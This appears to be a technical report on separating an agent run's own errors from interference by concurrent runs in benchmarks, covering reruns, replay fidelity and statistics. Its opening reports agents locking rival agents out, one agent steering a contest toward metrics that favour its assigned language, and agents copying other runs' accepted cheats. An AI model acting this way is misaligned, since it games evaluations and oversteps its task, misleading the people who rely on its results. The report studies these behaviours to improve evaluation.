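The 98% figure describes only how the trials ended. Agents using Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview sometimes locked the others out and later reversed this. A person whose work depended on the program could have been harmed in the meantime. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at cooperating, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

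Running these agents one after another would have hidden the conflict between their instructions. Each could have converted the program to its assigned language and reported success, and the program would have ended up in the last agent's language. The serial-order test would accept this result because it doesn't check whether the instructions are compatible. Only the people who gave the instructions can resolve the conflict, by deciding which language they want.

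A score based only on the program's final language could also reward the wrong behaviour. An agent that locks out its rivals would pass, while three agents that stop and ask a human would all fail. In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. That was better than sabotage, but in one case the agent assigned to Rust looked for seemingly neutral measures that would favour Rust. Evaluators therefore have to examine how an agent won as well as whether it did.

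Obstruction can be useful when the other agent is cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the record had labelled the cheat "accepted". In a live team, the amount of cheating may therefore depend on a race between the warning and the acceptance. Vaid varied the label but not the timing of the warning, so this still needs a direct test.

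Agents may also notice cheating but be unable to stop it. tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents in the DeepMind experiment objected, for example by checking suspicious proofs or warning others. They had no means of removing the false proofs or changing the checker.

### Scoring misconduct that began in another run

Suppose run B finds a cheat in run A's files and copies it. The idea came from A, but B still carried it out. Wu and colleagues distinguish originating an unsafe strategy from adopting one, and an evaluator needs to record which happened.

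If B passes by copying A's method, its score is weak evidence of whether B could have solved the task. B's cheating is still evidence about the model, because an agent can see the same material and refuse to copy it, as Claude Opus 5.5 did. Discarding the run would lose that evidence, but counting B as if it had worked alone would exaggerate how often the model starts cheating by itself.

The difference can be large. If e is the share of runs that see an accepted cheat, the overall rate of cheating is

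overall rate = (1 − e) × rate without exposure + e × rate with exposure

For gpt-4.1, Vaid's two rates were 9% and 86%. The table applies them to different levels of exposure, assuming the rates stay the same.

| Runs that see an accepted cheat | Runs that cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 48% |
| All | 86% |

The model is the same in every row, so the overall rate partly reflects how well the harness kept the runs apart. Evaluators would be more informative if they published the two rates separately, along with the share of runs that saw another agent's cheat.

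Vaid recommends that evaluations of leading models deliberately let agents see other agents' graded work. This is sensible for models that will work in teams, since testing agents alone would have missed most of the cheating in these experiments. The recommendation doesn't justify accidental exposure, because the evaluator then doesn't know what each agent saw.

Comparing the finished files may not reveal that one agent (A) influenced another (B). In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, even after seeing an example. The log of what B read is better evidence, but it can't show whether B would have cheated anyway. The evaluator has to run B again without A's files to find that out.

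## How can an evaluator tell a run's own error from another run's effect?

An evaluator has to ask whether a failed run would have failed without the other run, and whether the agent could have avoided the failure. Repeating the run with and without the other run's writes can answer the first question. The second depends on the information and tools the agent had and on what the task required.

### Cause and avoidability

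In the stale read from the stock example, agent B emailed a customer an offer of 10 units after agent A had reserved 3. Without A, the email would have been correct, so A's write was a cause of the failure. But B could also have avoided the failure by rereading the record just before sending the email. The table shows how the two answers can combine.

| | The agent could have avoided it | The agent couldn't have avoided it |
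|---|---|---|
| It wouldn't have failed alone | B emails an outdated stock figure without reading the record again | Another run's delayed write replaces B's correct value after B has finished |
| It would have failed alone | B misreads an order for 3 units as an order for 5 | The task's database is broken from the start |

If the runs were supposed to be separate, the evaluator should remove A's effect from B's score, even if B was careless. B's carelessness should count in its score if the test was meant to measure how runs handle shared resources.

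*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends first determining whether a fault lies in the task or environment, the recorded evidence, the evaluator or the agent, and asking what went wrong in the agent's reasoning only if the fault lies with the agent. This order is sensible because it is easy to invent a plausible explanation for an error the agent didn't make.

### When should an agent check again?

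Almost any stale read looks avoidable in hindsight. An evaluator can fairly expect another check only if the agent had reason to think the value might change, could have read it again, and would have seen the change by doing so. In the canary case, another check would not have shown agent B a change, because the service was still on the bad image when B copied it.

Checking also takes time, so an agent can't reread everything before every step. A check is worth making when

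chance of a change × harm from acting on the old value > cost of checking

By the earlier formula, if another agent makes a conflicting write every ten minutes on average, a value read 60 seconds ago has a 9.5% chance of being out of date. Rereading is then worthwhile if the harm from acting on an outdated value would be more than about ten times the trouble of rereading. A quick database query is clearly worthwhile before an email that promises stock to a customer, but it may not be before a private note that the agent can correct later.

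The task should also make clear whether B is expected to allow for other agents' changes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* argues that a checker is valid only if it tests exactly what the task states. If the instructions say that other agents are selling the same stock, a grader can reasonably penalise B for not rereading. But if they present the database as B's own copy, the grader would be testing a requirement that B could not have known about.

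### Is the failure final?

An evaluator should also confirm that a failed run's result can no longer change. Casheekar and Tangirala propose giving a final label of success or failure only after dealing with every pending operation that could change the outcome. An evaluator can block the operation, follow it until its effect is known, or show that all its possible effects lead to the same label. Otherwise, the evaluator should report the run as unresolved.

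Suppose a task passes if at least 5 units remain in stock. The record shows 9, and one write is still pending. If that write can remove at most 3 units, the pass is final. If it can remove 5, the run is unresolved until the write finishes or the service confirms that it has cancelled the write. The result also depends on the deadline, so a missing reservation may already be a final failure if it had to exist when the agent stopped, but is still unresolved if it is due within 24 hours.

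Casheekar and Tangirala have a similar rule for counting runs as separate trials. The evaluator must first block every relevant route between the runs, or show that any route left open can't change either run's conditions or outcome. A run can meet one rule and break the other. For example, waiting for A's write to finish settles A's score, but the value A wrote may still be there when B starts.

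An ordinary log often records that an agent requested an operation but not what happened to it. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore propose an open-effects record, with an entry for anything that may remain active, change later or reach another run. The table shows an entry for the delayed write in their replay experiment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and task | Run A and its task |
| Starting action | A's write request, with its time and position in the log |
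| Resource | The stored value and the service that controls it |
| Handle | The request number, which lets the evaluator ask the service about the write |
| Status | Pending |
| Possible changes | The write may succeed, fail or be cancelled |
| Route to other runs | Run B reads the same stored value |
| Latest check | When the evaluator last asked the service, and the answer |
| Treatment in the analysis | Unresolved until the write has ended |

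The status and the treatment are separate because a decision about the analysis doesn't stop a pending write. If an evaluator leaves run A out of the results, its write will still reach run B. An empty record doesn't prove that nothing is pending, because only effects that the harness or the agent noticed are recorded.

### The diagnostic procedure

Once the outcome is final, the evaluator can work through six steps. The first two take little effort because they need only the log, and the other four need new runs.

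1. Reconstruct a timed log of every read and write by both runs, with the version of each item.
2. Test whether any serial order of the runs explains the final state.
3. Rerun the failed task alone from the same starting state.
4. Rerun it while a script replays the other run's writes at their recorded times.
5. Reverse the order of the two runs.
6. Run both again, but prevent the other run's writes from reaching the shared state.

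A log of the stock email might look like this.

| Time | Run | Action | Version of the stock record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | B | Reads 10 | 1 |
| 12 s | A | Reads 10 | 1 |
| 20 s | A | Writes 7 | 2 |
| 35 s | B | Emails an offer of 10 | Relies on version 1 |

The version numbers are useful because the clocks on two machines may differ by more than the time between two actions. Here, an evaluator can tell from the version numbers that B's email relied on a version that A had already replaced.

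If no serial order explains the final state, the runs interfered through shared data. That still may not be why B failed, because the grader may never check the damaged record. If some serial order does explain the final state, that rules out a lost update but not a stale read, carryover or a shortage of memory. The stock email, for example, passes the serial-order test.

### Automatic detection

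Software can search logs for these patterns. Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* provides detectors for four kinds of fault, including stale generation, the formal version of a stale read. A machine-checked proof shows that the stale-generation detector flags exactly the logs that meet the formal definition, but that definition also covers harmless cases.

Khan estimated how many flags were harmless by asking agents to decide again with the newer value, keeping the rest of their context the same. If an agent's decision changes, that suggests the old value mattered.

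| Agent's job | Flagged cases tested | Cases in which the decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| Set the priority of a support ticket (constructed test) | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| Review a shared document | 43 | 43 (100%) |
| Resolve a ticket, using its priority | 33 | 18 (55%) |
| Write a definition in a shared document | 100 | 0 (0%) |

The agent writing a definition produced much the same text whatever it had read, so every flag for that job was a false alarm in practice. An evaluator can therefore use flags to choose which runs to investigate, but still needs an experiment to find the cause. Another model judged whether the free-text decisions had changed, and a person who checked 60 of its judgements agreed with 59.

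Khan also ran the stale-generation detector on 600 of the multi-agent runs behind the MAST taxonomy and found no cases. This weakens but doesn't refute Yang and colleagues' claim that stale reads explain many of the failures in that collection. Khan had to infer the reads and writes from transcripts and could convert only 48% of the 1,242 available. Few of the 600 runs contained the kind of shared state without which a stale read can't occur.

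### What the reruns imply

Each rerun changes one thing about the original situation, in which B ran beside A. The evaluator should repeat each condition many times and compare how often B fails.

| Condition | If B fails about as often as beside A | If B fails much less often |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | B's own error, or a fault in the task or set-up | Something about A matters |
| B with A's recorded writes replayed | The writes are enough to cause the failures | A's use of resources, or its reactions to B, also matter |
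| B first, then A | A doesn't have to run before or during B | The failures depend on what A does before or during B |
| B beside A, with A's writes diverted | A's use of memory, processor time or quota is a likely cause | A's writes are necessary |

When the order is reversed, the evaluator has to score B before A starts, or a later write by A could still change the result. The harness can divert A's writes to a private copy. If it blocked them instead, A would get errors and behave differently.

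A live agent won't work at the same speed twice, so a write replayed at its recorded time may not land between B's read and its email. To recreate the stale read, the harness should trigger the write right after B's first read of the stock record, as some of the staged tests did. An evaluator who has the budget should replay the write both ways.

### A worked case

Suppose B fails 12 of 20 times beside A and 2 of 20 times alone, or 60% against 10%. The difference is 50 percentage points. Its standard error is

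√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 20) ≈ 0.13

The rough 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, or about 25 to 75 points. If A made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about once in 450 such experiments. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that A's presence matters, but not about how much it matters.

The other conditions narrow down the reason. Suppose they give these results, which are also invented.

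| Condition | B's failures |
|---|---|
| Beside A | 12 of 20 |
| Alone | 2 of 20 |
| With A's writes replayed | 11 of 20 |
| Before A | 2 of 20 |
| Beside A, with A's writes diverted | 3 of 20 |

Replaying the writes brings back nearly all the failures, and diverting them removes most, so the writes are the likely cause. If B had still failed 11 times with the writes diverted, the evaluator should have looked for a shortage of memory or requests. The evaluator should also mix runs from the different conditions in random order, because otherwise a temporary slowdown at the model provider might affect only one condition.

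An evaluator can't tell from these rates what caused each failure. B fails about 2 times in 20 by itself, so we would expect that at least 10 of its 12 failures beside A wouldn't have happened if B had run alone. To find out which ones, the evaluator has to check the logs for runs in which A changed something between B's read and B's action.

### Why one rerun settles nothing

If run B fails alongside run A, one passing rerun of B alone is only weak evidence that A caused the failure. Suppose A had no effect and B fails this task 60% of the time anyway. B would still pass a single rerun 40% of the time. If A did matter and B fails only 10% of the time alone, it would pass 90% of the time. One pass is therefore only 2.25 times as likely if A mattered as if it didn't. Five passes in a row would be about 58 times as likely.

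An agent's benchmark score can vary between repeated runs of the same configuration. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, using three models and two harnesses. Each configuration ran the whole benchmark ten times, and the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations. The variation persisted at temperature zero.

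Results on individual tasks varied far more. With one model and harness, the average success rate was 34.4%. In five attempts, the agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 15.5% every time. So about 37% of the tasks had both passes and failures, and an evaluator could easily have mistaken any of those failures for interference from another run.

The initial difference between two attempts can be very small. In one pair, two runs at temperature zero had to change how Django splits long lists into pages, and their first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run decided to "search for" the relevant code and looked in a single file, while the other decided to "check" the source code and searched a whole directory. The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second passed.

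The number of repeats an evaluator needs depends mostly on the size of the effect. By the usual approximation, about ten runs in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 60%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% with the same probability takes about 200 in each. An evaluator can therefore confirm severe interference on a single task with fairly few runs, but will often miss mild interference.

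### Restoring the same starting state

These comparisons assume that each rerun begins from the same state, which is harder to arrange than it seems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states partway through tasks and restored each one several times. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. The restored copies all agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

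The saved copies had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. When the researchers restored that position as well, all 24 matched the original. An evaluator who only compared the copies with one another would have missed the problem. It is safer to restore a state, change nothing, and compare what follows with the original run.

How many runs replay successfully also depends on what counts as a match. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They counted a replay as a match if it produced the same printed output, database changes and test results. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched. When they reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Ignoring the printed output raised these figures to 66 and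 70, because most of the mismatches were in messages about when login tokens would expire.

Ignoring those messages is reasonable when replaying fixed code, but a live agent might react to them. Liu and Lu also label a replay "unknown" rather than "different" if it ends before they can compare its final state. This distinction is useful because evaluators may otherwise count a crashed replay as evidence of interference.

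### Testing a single decision

Rerunning a whole task gives the agent many chances to take a different path for unrelated reasons. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on improving the information that harnesses give to agents, avoids this by keeping the earlier steps fixed and changing only the model's input at one decision. In the stock example, the harness would restore the state just before B sends the email and show B a stock of either 10 or 7 units.

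Restarting an agent gives it another chance to succeed, and Canale and Soulis (2026) measure this effect in *ReplayRCA*. In their benchmark, a model tries to repair a failed run by replacing one action. They restore the state before that action, make the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action.

effect of the repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

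An evaluator can test for a stale read in the same way, by showing B the current stock figure in half the restarts and the old one again in the other half. If B succeeds 80% of the time with the current figure and 30% with the old one, the stale read accounts for 50 points. Without the placebo restarts, which repeat the old figure, the evaluator would have credited the current figure with all 80.

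Many runs are too unstable for this method. Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if it recovered in at most 20% of the placebo restarts, and a successful one only if it succeeded again in at least 80%. Of 143 candidates, 40 didn't meet this standard, even though Canale and Soulis had already kept only tasks that the agent failed repeatedly.

Evaluators can also randomise these changes while the agents work, without restoring any saved state. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) pause an agent at chosen points, such as before a tool call, and decide at random whether to intervene. Because the choice is random, the difference between final results with and without the intervention estimates its effect. In a customer-service benchmark, they found that reviewing tool calls before execution helped with several kinds of order.

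An evaluator could study interference by having the harness decide at random, before each email, whether to give B the latest stock figure. This would estimate how much stale figures matter across many emails, but wouldn't explain any particular failure. The method also assumes that different pairs of A and B don't affect one another, so each pair would need its own database. Otherwise, a write from one pair might spoil the comparison in another.

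### Lessons from order-dependent software tests

Programmers have a similar problem with flaky software tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. One common cause is that an earlier test has changed something the flaky test relies on. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of affected test by running each one alone. A "victim" passes alone but fails after a "polluter" has changed the shared state. A "brittle" test fails alone but passes after a "state-setter" has prepared what it needs.

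Agent runs can be brittle too. B might pass only because A had already installed a package that B couldn't have installed itself. The evaluator might never investigate, because B passed. Rerunning only the failures would find victims but miss brittle runs, so some passes need to go through the procedure as well.

A third test can hide one test's effect on another. *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) describes "cleaners", tests that happen to reset the shared state between a polluter and its victim. If run C restores the stock record after A has changed it, B passes, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that A is harmless. Testing A and B as a pair, with nothing in between, avoids this mistake.

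Trying every order soon becomes impractical, since ten runs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. According to *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review of the field, programmers instead run tests in reverse order, in random orders and in short subsets. One tool, DTDetector, can limit its search to tests that depend on the same data. Evaluators could similarly use their logs to pick pairs of runs that touch the same items, though they would miss any connection the logs don't record.

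Unlike most software tests, an agent may fail some of the time even when it runs alone. *On the Use of Mutation in Injecting Test Order-Dependency* (2021) describes FLAKER, a tool that first runs each test alone 100 times to check that the result is always the same. If the result then changes when the tests run in another order, the order is the likely cause. An agent that fails 10% of the time would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing all 100 times, so evaluators have to compare failure rates with and without concurrent runs, which takes many more trials.

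*ChainSWE* (2026) makes such a comparison with programming agents that fix a series of bugs in one repository. In one condition, the harness resets the repository before each bug and applies the correct fixes for the earlier ones. In the other, each attempt inherits whatever the agent did before. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite success rates of 58.9% per bug with the reset and 36.5% without it, and report that inherited state accounted for 48% of the failures on later bugs. Although inherited state caused those failures, some of the agents might still have noticed and repaired the earlier mistakes.

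### When the evidence is incomplete

Sometimes the log doesn't settle whether a run passed, failed or suffered interference. The evaluator can then calculate the range of possible scores. If N runs finished, of which P definitely passed and U are unresolved, the success rate lies between

P / N and (P + U) / N

If 70 runs pass, 20 fail and 10 are unresolved, for example, the pass rate is between 70% and 80%. This range covers only the uncertainty from the unresolved runs and ignores chance variation between runs, so it isn't a confidence interval.

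Gao and Zhou applied this idea to existing benchmarks in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* (2026). They checked whether each run's stored files supported the benchmark's verdict.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range that the files support |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% |
| tau3-retail | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% |
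| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% |

The range for AndroidWorld is wide because half its runs lacked enough evidence of the phone's final state. In tau3-retail, nearly every run had enough evidence to decide the outcome, but that evidence contradicted the benchmark's verdict in 24 cases. These are problems of missing evidence and faulty graders, with no sign that other runs caused them. But an evaluator who can't tell whether another run interfered with a failed run can report a range in the same way.

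Runs that stopped early need a separate count, because they would look like the agent's errors if they were counted as failures. In *AgentEval*, Ruiqi Gao (2026) started 32 runs of business tasks such as refunds. Thirty finished, with 23 passes, 2 failures and 5 unresolved results, and the paper reports the two interrupted runs separately.

Few evaluators publish enough information for others to tell a run's own error from another run's effect. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular repositories for training and testing agents. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. The paper proposes publishing each score with a "rollout card" that preserves the task, the agent's actions, the environment's responses, the timing and any failures. A "drops manifest" lists the information the score left out.

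Rollout cards would help with most of the procedure, but run B's card alone may not show what run A did. To diagnose interference, evaluators also need to keep A's record and use shared version numbers to put both runs' actions in order.

### Failures with several causes

When either of two causes is enough to make a run fail, removing one at a time can make both look harmless. Suppose run A's write makes run B's stock figure outdated, and a memory shortage also tends to crash B. The table gives invented failure rates for two situations.

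| What B faces | Either cause is enough | Both causes are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Only A's write | 60% | 10% |
| Only the memory shortage | 60% | 10% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

If A's write and the shortage are each enough to make B fail, removing only one of them leaves the failure rate at 60%, and the evaluator might then blame the agent. The evaluator has to remove both to see that B rarely fails without them.

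*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides responsibility between interacting causes using the Shapley value, which averages the change each cause makes when the causes are added one at a time, in every possible order. If either cause is enough, A's write adds 50 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its share is 25 points. If both are necessary, it adds the 50 points only when it comes second, so its share is still 25. Because the two situations need different remedies but produce the same shares, evaluators should also publish all four failure rates.

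The whole procedure will still miss some interference, because repeating a run doesn't help if every repeat contains the same hidden influence. Suppose A leaves a message on a public website and B reads it. If the message is still there when the evaluator reruns B "alone", B will fail at the same rate, and the evaluator will wrongly call the failure B's own error.

### Choosing a label

The table gives the evidence for each label. A memory shortage counts as interference if another run caused it, and as an infrastructure fault if it would have happened on an otherwise empty machine. An evaluator should record separately whether the agent could have avoided the failure, because a run correctly labelled "interference" may still contain a careless decision.

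| Label | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Own error | The outcome is final. The agent fails about as often alone, from a verified starting state, and the task, grader and infrastructure worked. |
| Interference | The outcome is final. Failures are clearly more common beside the other run, and become rarer when the evaluator removes its writes or its use of resources. The log shows how the effect could have reached this run. |
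| Infrastructure fault | System records show that a service, machine or harness failed, and neither the agent nor another run caused it. |
| Mixed | The outcome is final, and tests or logs show that at least two of these causes contributed. One example is an agent that misreads its order and also uses a stock figure that another run has made out of date. |
| Unresolved | An operation is still pending, important records are missing, the replay doesn't match the original, or there are too few repeats to tell the explanations apart. |

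## What does interference do to benchmark statistics?

Interference can bias a benchmark's average score, and extra runs won't remove that bias. It can also make runs succeed or fail together, which usually makes the error bar too narrow and changes what pass@k and pass^k measure.

### What the error bar assumes

An agent that passes 300 of 400 runs scores 75%, but another 400 runs would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for results that are either pass or fail:

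standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of runs that pass and n is the number of runs. If 300 of 400 runs pass, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about 4.2 points either side of 75%.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, meaning that once you know the overall rate, one run's result doesn't help you predict another's. Lucky passes and unlucky failures then tend to cancel out, but not if a service goes down and ten runs fail together.

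Runs can also be correlated without any interference. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Casheekar and Tangirala likewise count runs as connected only when one affects another, not whenever they are correlated. The error bar has to allow for both kinds of correlation, but isolating the runs would not remove the correlation between questions about the same passage.

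### Three runs and one shared service

Evaluators often repeat a task k times and report one of two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that they all do. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent,

pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. If its runs are independent, the chance that three runs all succeed is 0.75³ ≈ 42%.

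Now suppose the three runs rely on one service that is down 10% of the time, and all three fail when it is down. When the service works, each run independently succeeds 83.3% of the time. The single-run success rate is still 0.9 × 83.3% = 75%, but all three runs succeed about 52% of the time (0.9 × 0.833³).

| | Independent runs | Runs sharing the service |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 75% | 75% |
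| All three succeed (pass^3) | 42% | 52% |
| At least one succeeds (pass@3) | 98% | 90% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that the two measures always move in these directions when runs share a hidden condition that affects their chances but are otherwise independent. It suggests using the gap between the measured pass^k and p^k (10 points here) as a sign of hidden correlation.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same sign. If an agent always passes half the tasks and passes the other half 50% of the time, its average is 75% and its pass^3 is 56%, even if the runs are isolated. An evaluator looking for interference should therefore calculate the gap separately for each task, which takes many runs per task.

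The 52% figure is accurate for three runs launched together on that service. But a customer who uses the agent on three different days, when outages are unrelated, will get three successes only 42% of the time. An evaluator who launches all attempts together would therefore overstate the agent's reliability.

Competition between runs has the opposite effect. Suppose two agents each need 6 of the 10 units in stock, and the system correctly gives them to whichever agent requests them first. Exactly one agent succeeds each time, so the single-run success rate is 50%. If the runs were independent, both would succeed 25% of the time and at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but the true figures are 0% and 100%.

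### Bias without noise, and noise without bias

The stock example also shows that an average can be stable but badly wrong. Every pair of runs scores exactly 50%, so the average never varies, but it is 50 percentage points too low if each agent would have succeeded alone.

Interference can also correlate the results of runs without biasing their average. Suppose earlier runs leave behind files that help half the later groups of runs and hurt the other half equally. The expected average is unchanged, but the groups' scores differ more than they would if the runs were independent, so the simple error bar is too narrow.

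Both problems often occur together. In the service example, outages make the runs fail together and also lower the score from 83.3% to 75%. With 40,000 runs, each using its own copy of the service that fails independently, the 95% interval would shrink to about 0.4 points either side of 75% and still exclude 83.3%. The 8.3-point drop is a bias if the score is meant to describe the agent alone, but not if it is meant to describe the agent together with that service.

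### The design effect

The design effect measures how much correlation inflates the variance of an average. For groups of m runs, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)c

where c is the correlation between two runs in the same group. Each run has m − 1 companions, and each companion adds c to the variance that the run would contribute by itself. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information.

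If 400 runs are done in pairs with a within-pair correlation of c = 0.5, the design effect is 1.5, so the runs give as much information as about 267 independent runs. At a score of 75%, the 95% margin of error grows from 4.2 to 5.2 percentage points.

In the service example, two runs both succeed 62.5% of the time, compared with 56.25% if they were independent. Dividing the difference by p(1 − p) = 18.75% gives c = 1/3. This correlation stays the same however many runs share the service, but larger groups lose more information. The table shows the effect on 400 runs.

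| Runs sharing each copy of the service | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 1.33 | 300 | 4.9 points |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 6.0 points |
| 20 | 7.33 | 55 | 11.5 points |

If all 400 runs relied on one copy of the service at the same time, they would give about as much information as three independent runs. The evaluator couldn't discover this from the scores, because there would be no second group to compare them with. Spreading the runs over several days or several copies would therefore improve the estimate more than adding runs to the same batch.

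Correlations can be much higher than one third. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between judgements of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements gave less information than two independent ones. An evaluator therefore can't remove a model grader's errors just by repeating the question.

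Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the design effect to safety tests, where correlation can make a clean result misleading. If a model behaves harmfully in 1% of tests, there is about a 5% chance that 300 independent tests will all miss the harm. If the tests come in groups of ten that always give the same result, they are equivalent to only 30 independent tests, and the chance of missing the harm rises to 74%. Kaur warns that the design effect only approximates the change in variance, so for rare events an evaluator should model the correlation directly, for example with a beta-binomial distribution.

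Evaluators don't have to estimate c to correct an ordinary average. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the results directly:

clustered variance = simple variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs in the same group, where sᵢ and sⱼ are their scores and s̄ is the overall average. Two runs that both score above average, or both below, increase the variance. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do the calculation, but the evaluator has to know which runs belong together. If run A shares a machine with B, and B shares an account with C, all three belong in one group. Readers can rarely check the grouping from published reports. Kaur examined nine public disclosures from leading developers and found that none reported how results depended on one another.

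Grouping connected runs corrects the estimate of uncertainty but does not remove bias. When Casheekar and Tangirala treated the 400 connected runs in their replay experiment as 200 pairs, the number of observations halved, but run A's delayed write had still changed run B's score in 150 of the pairs. A wider error bar around a biased average reflects chance variation more accurately, but it may still exclude the score that isolated runs would have given.

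### When one run's treatment affects another

To estimate the bias, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened without the interference. Statisticians have studied this problem in medicine and social science, where a "treatment" is whatever the experimenter assigns, such as a vaccine. They usually assume that a person's outcome depends only on that person's treatment. Hudgens and Halloran (2008) drop this assumption in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* because one person's vaccination can also protect others.

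For agents, the treatment might be a new tool, a larger memory limit or a different model. Without interference, each run has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without. With interference, its outcome can depend on every run's treatment:

Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, z_N)

Here Yᵢ is run i's outcome, and each z is 1 if that run gets the treatment and 0 if it doesn't. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) points out that this gives each unit 2^N possible outcomes. With 400 runs, that number has 121 digits, so no experiment could estimate them all.

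The problem becomes manageable if we assume that runs affect only other runs in their group, such as those on the same machine, and that the share of treated neighbours matters but not which ones are treated. With two runs on each machine, each run then has four potential outcomes, depending on whether it and its neighbour are treated.

Suppose a new setting lets an agent run its software tests in parallel, which is faster but uses more memory. The table gives invented success rates for an agent that shares a machine with one neighbour.

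| | Neighbour without the setting | Neighbour with the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the setting | 70% | 55% |
| Agent with the setting | 80% | 62% |

The direct effect is what the setting does to the agent that has it, while its neighbour stays the same. This is a gain of 10 points beside a neighbour without the setting and 7 beside a neighbour with it. The spillover effect is what the neighbour's setting does to an agent without it, a loss of 15 points. Switching both agents to the new setting changes their success rate from 70% to 62%:

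7 − 15 = −8 points

An ordinary experiment would lead the evaluator to adopt the setting. If a coin toss decides each agent's setting, agents with it average 71% and agents without it average 62.5%, an apparent gain of 8.5 points. The assignment is properly random, but the experiment compares agents that benefit from the setting with agents harmed by neighbours that use it.

*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) describes Netflix experiments that capped the data rate of some video streams to reduce congestion. It concludes that tests on a small fraction of traffic don't accurately predict what happens when everyone gets the change. Capped and uncapped streams shared the same network, so capping some could also free capacity for the others. Evaluators who compare two models side by side on one machine risk getting similarly misleading results, especially if one model uses much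 more memory.

### Randomising what runs share

In a two-stage experiment, researchers randomly assign each group a treatment rate, then randomly choose who in the group gets the treatment. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* used this design in a health trial in Honduras, assigning each village a treatment rate and then choosing which households would take part. Comparing untreated households in treated villages with households in untreated villages gives the spillover, because neither group received the programme.

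An agent evaluation can use the same approach and also randomise the sharing itself:

1. Divide the runs into groups at random, so that long or difficult tasks don't all end up together.
2. Randomly assign each group a shared environment or separate ones, and one of several numbers of runs to start at once.
3. Randomly choose the order of the runs within each group, and which of them get any treatment under test.
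4. Give each group a fresh environment, and check that pending operations from other groups can't reach it.
5. Compare the conditions, using the group as the unit of analysis.

*Randomization Inference for Composite Experiments with Spillovers and Peer Effects* (2021) analyses designs that form groups at random and then randomise a treatment among their members. It combines a unit's own treatment and the make-up of its group into one "exposure", so a single analysis can cover both.

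Varying the environment and the timing can separate several kinds of interference, even without a treatment. The figures below are invented average success rates for pairs of runs on one machine.

| | One after the other | At the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | 75% | 72% |
| Shared environment | 70% | 58% |

Running agents at the same time in separate environments lowers the average score by 3 points, mainly because they compete for capacity. Running them one after the other in a shared environment lowers it by 5 points because of carryover. Carryover affects only the second run, so that run loses about 10 points. Randomizing the order keeps the harder tasks from always going second. Running agents at the same time in a shared environment lowers the average by 17 points. If the effects add up, races in the shared environment account for the remaining 9 points. They may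 not add up, because a memory shortage can slow an agent and give other runs more time to change what it has read.

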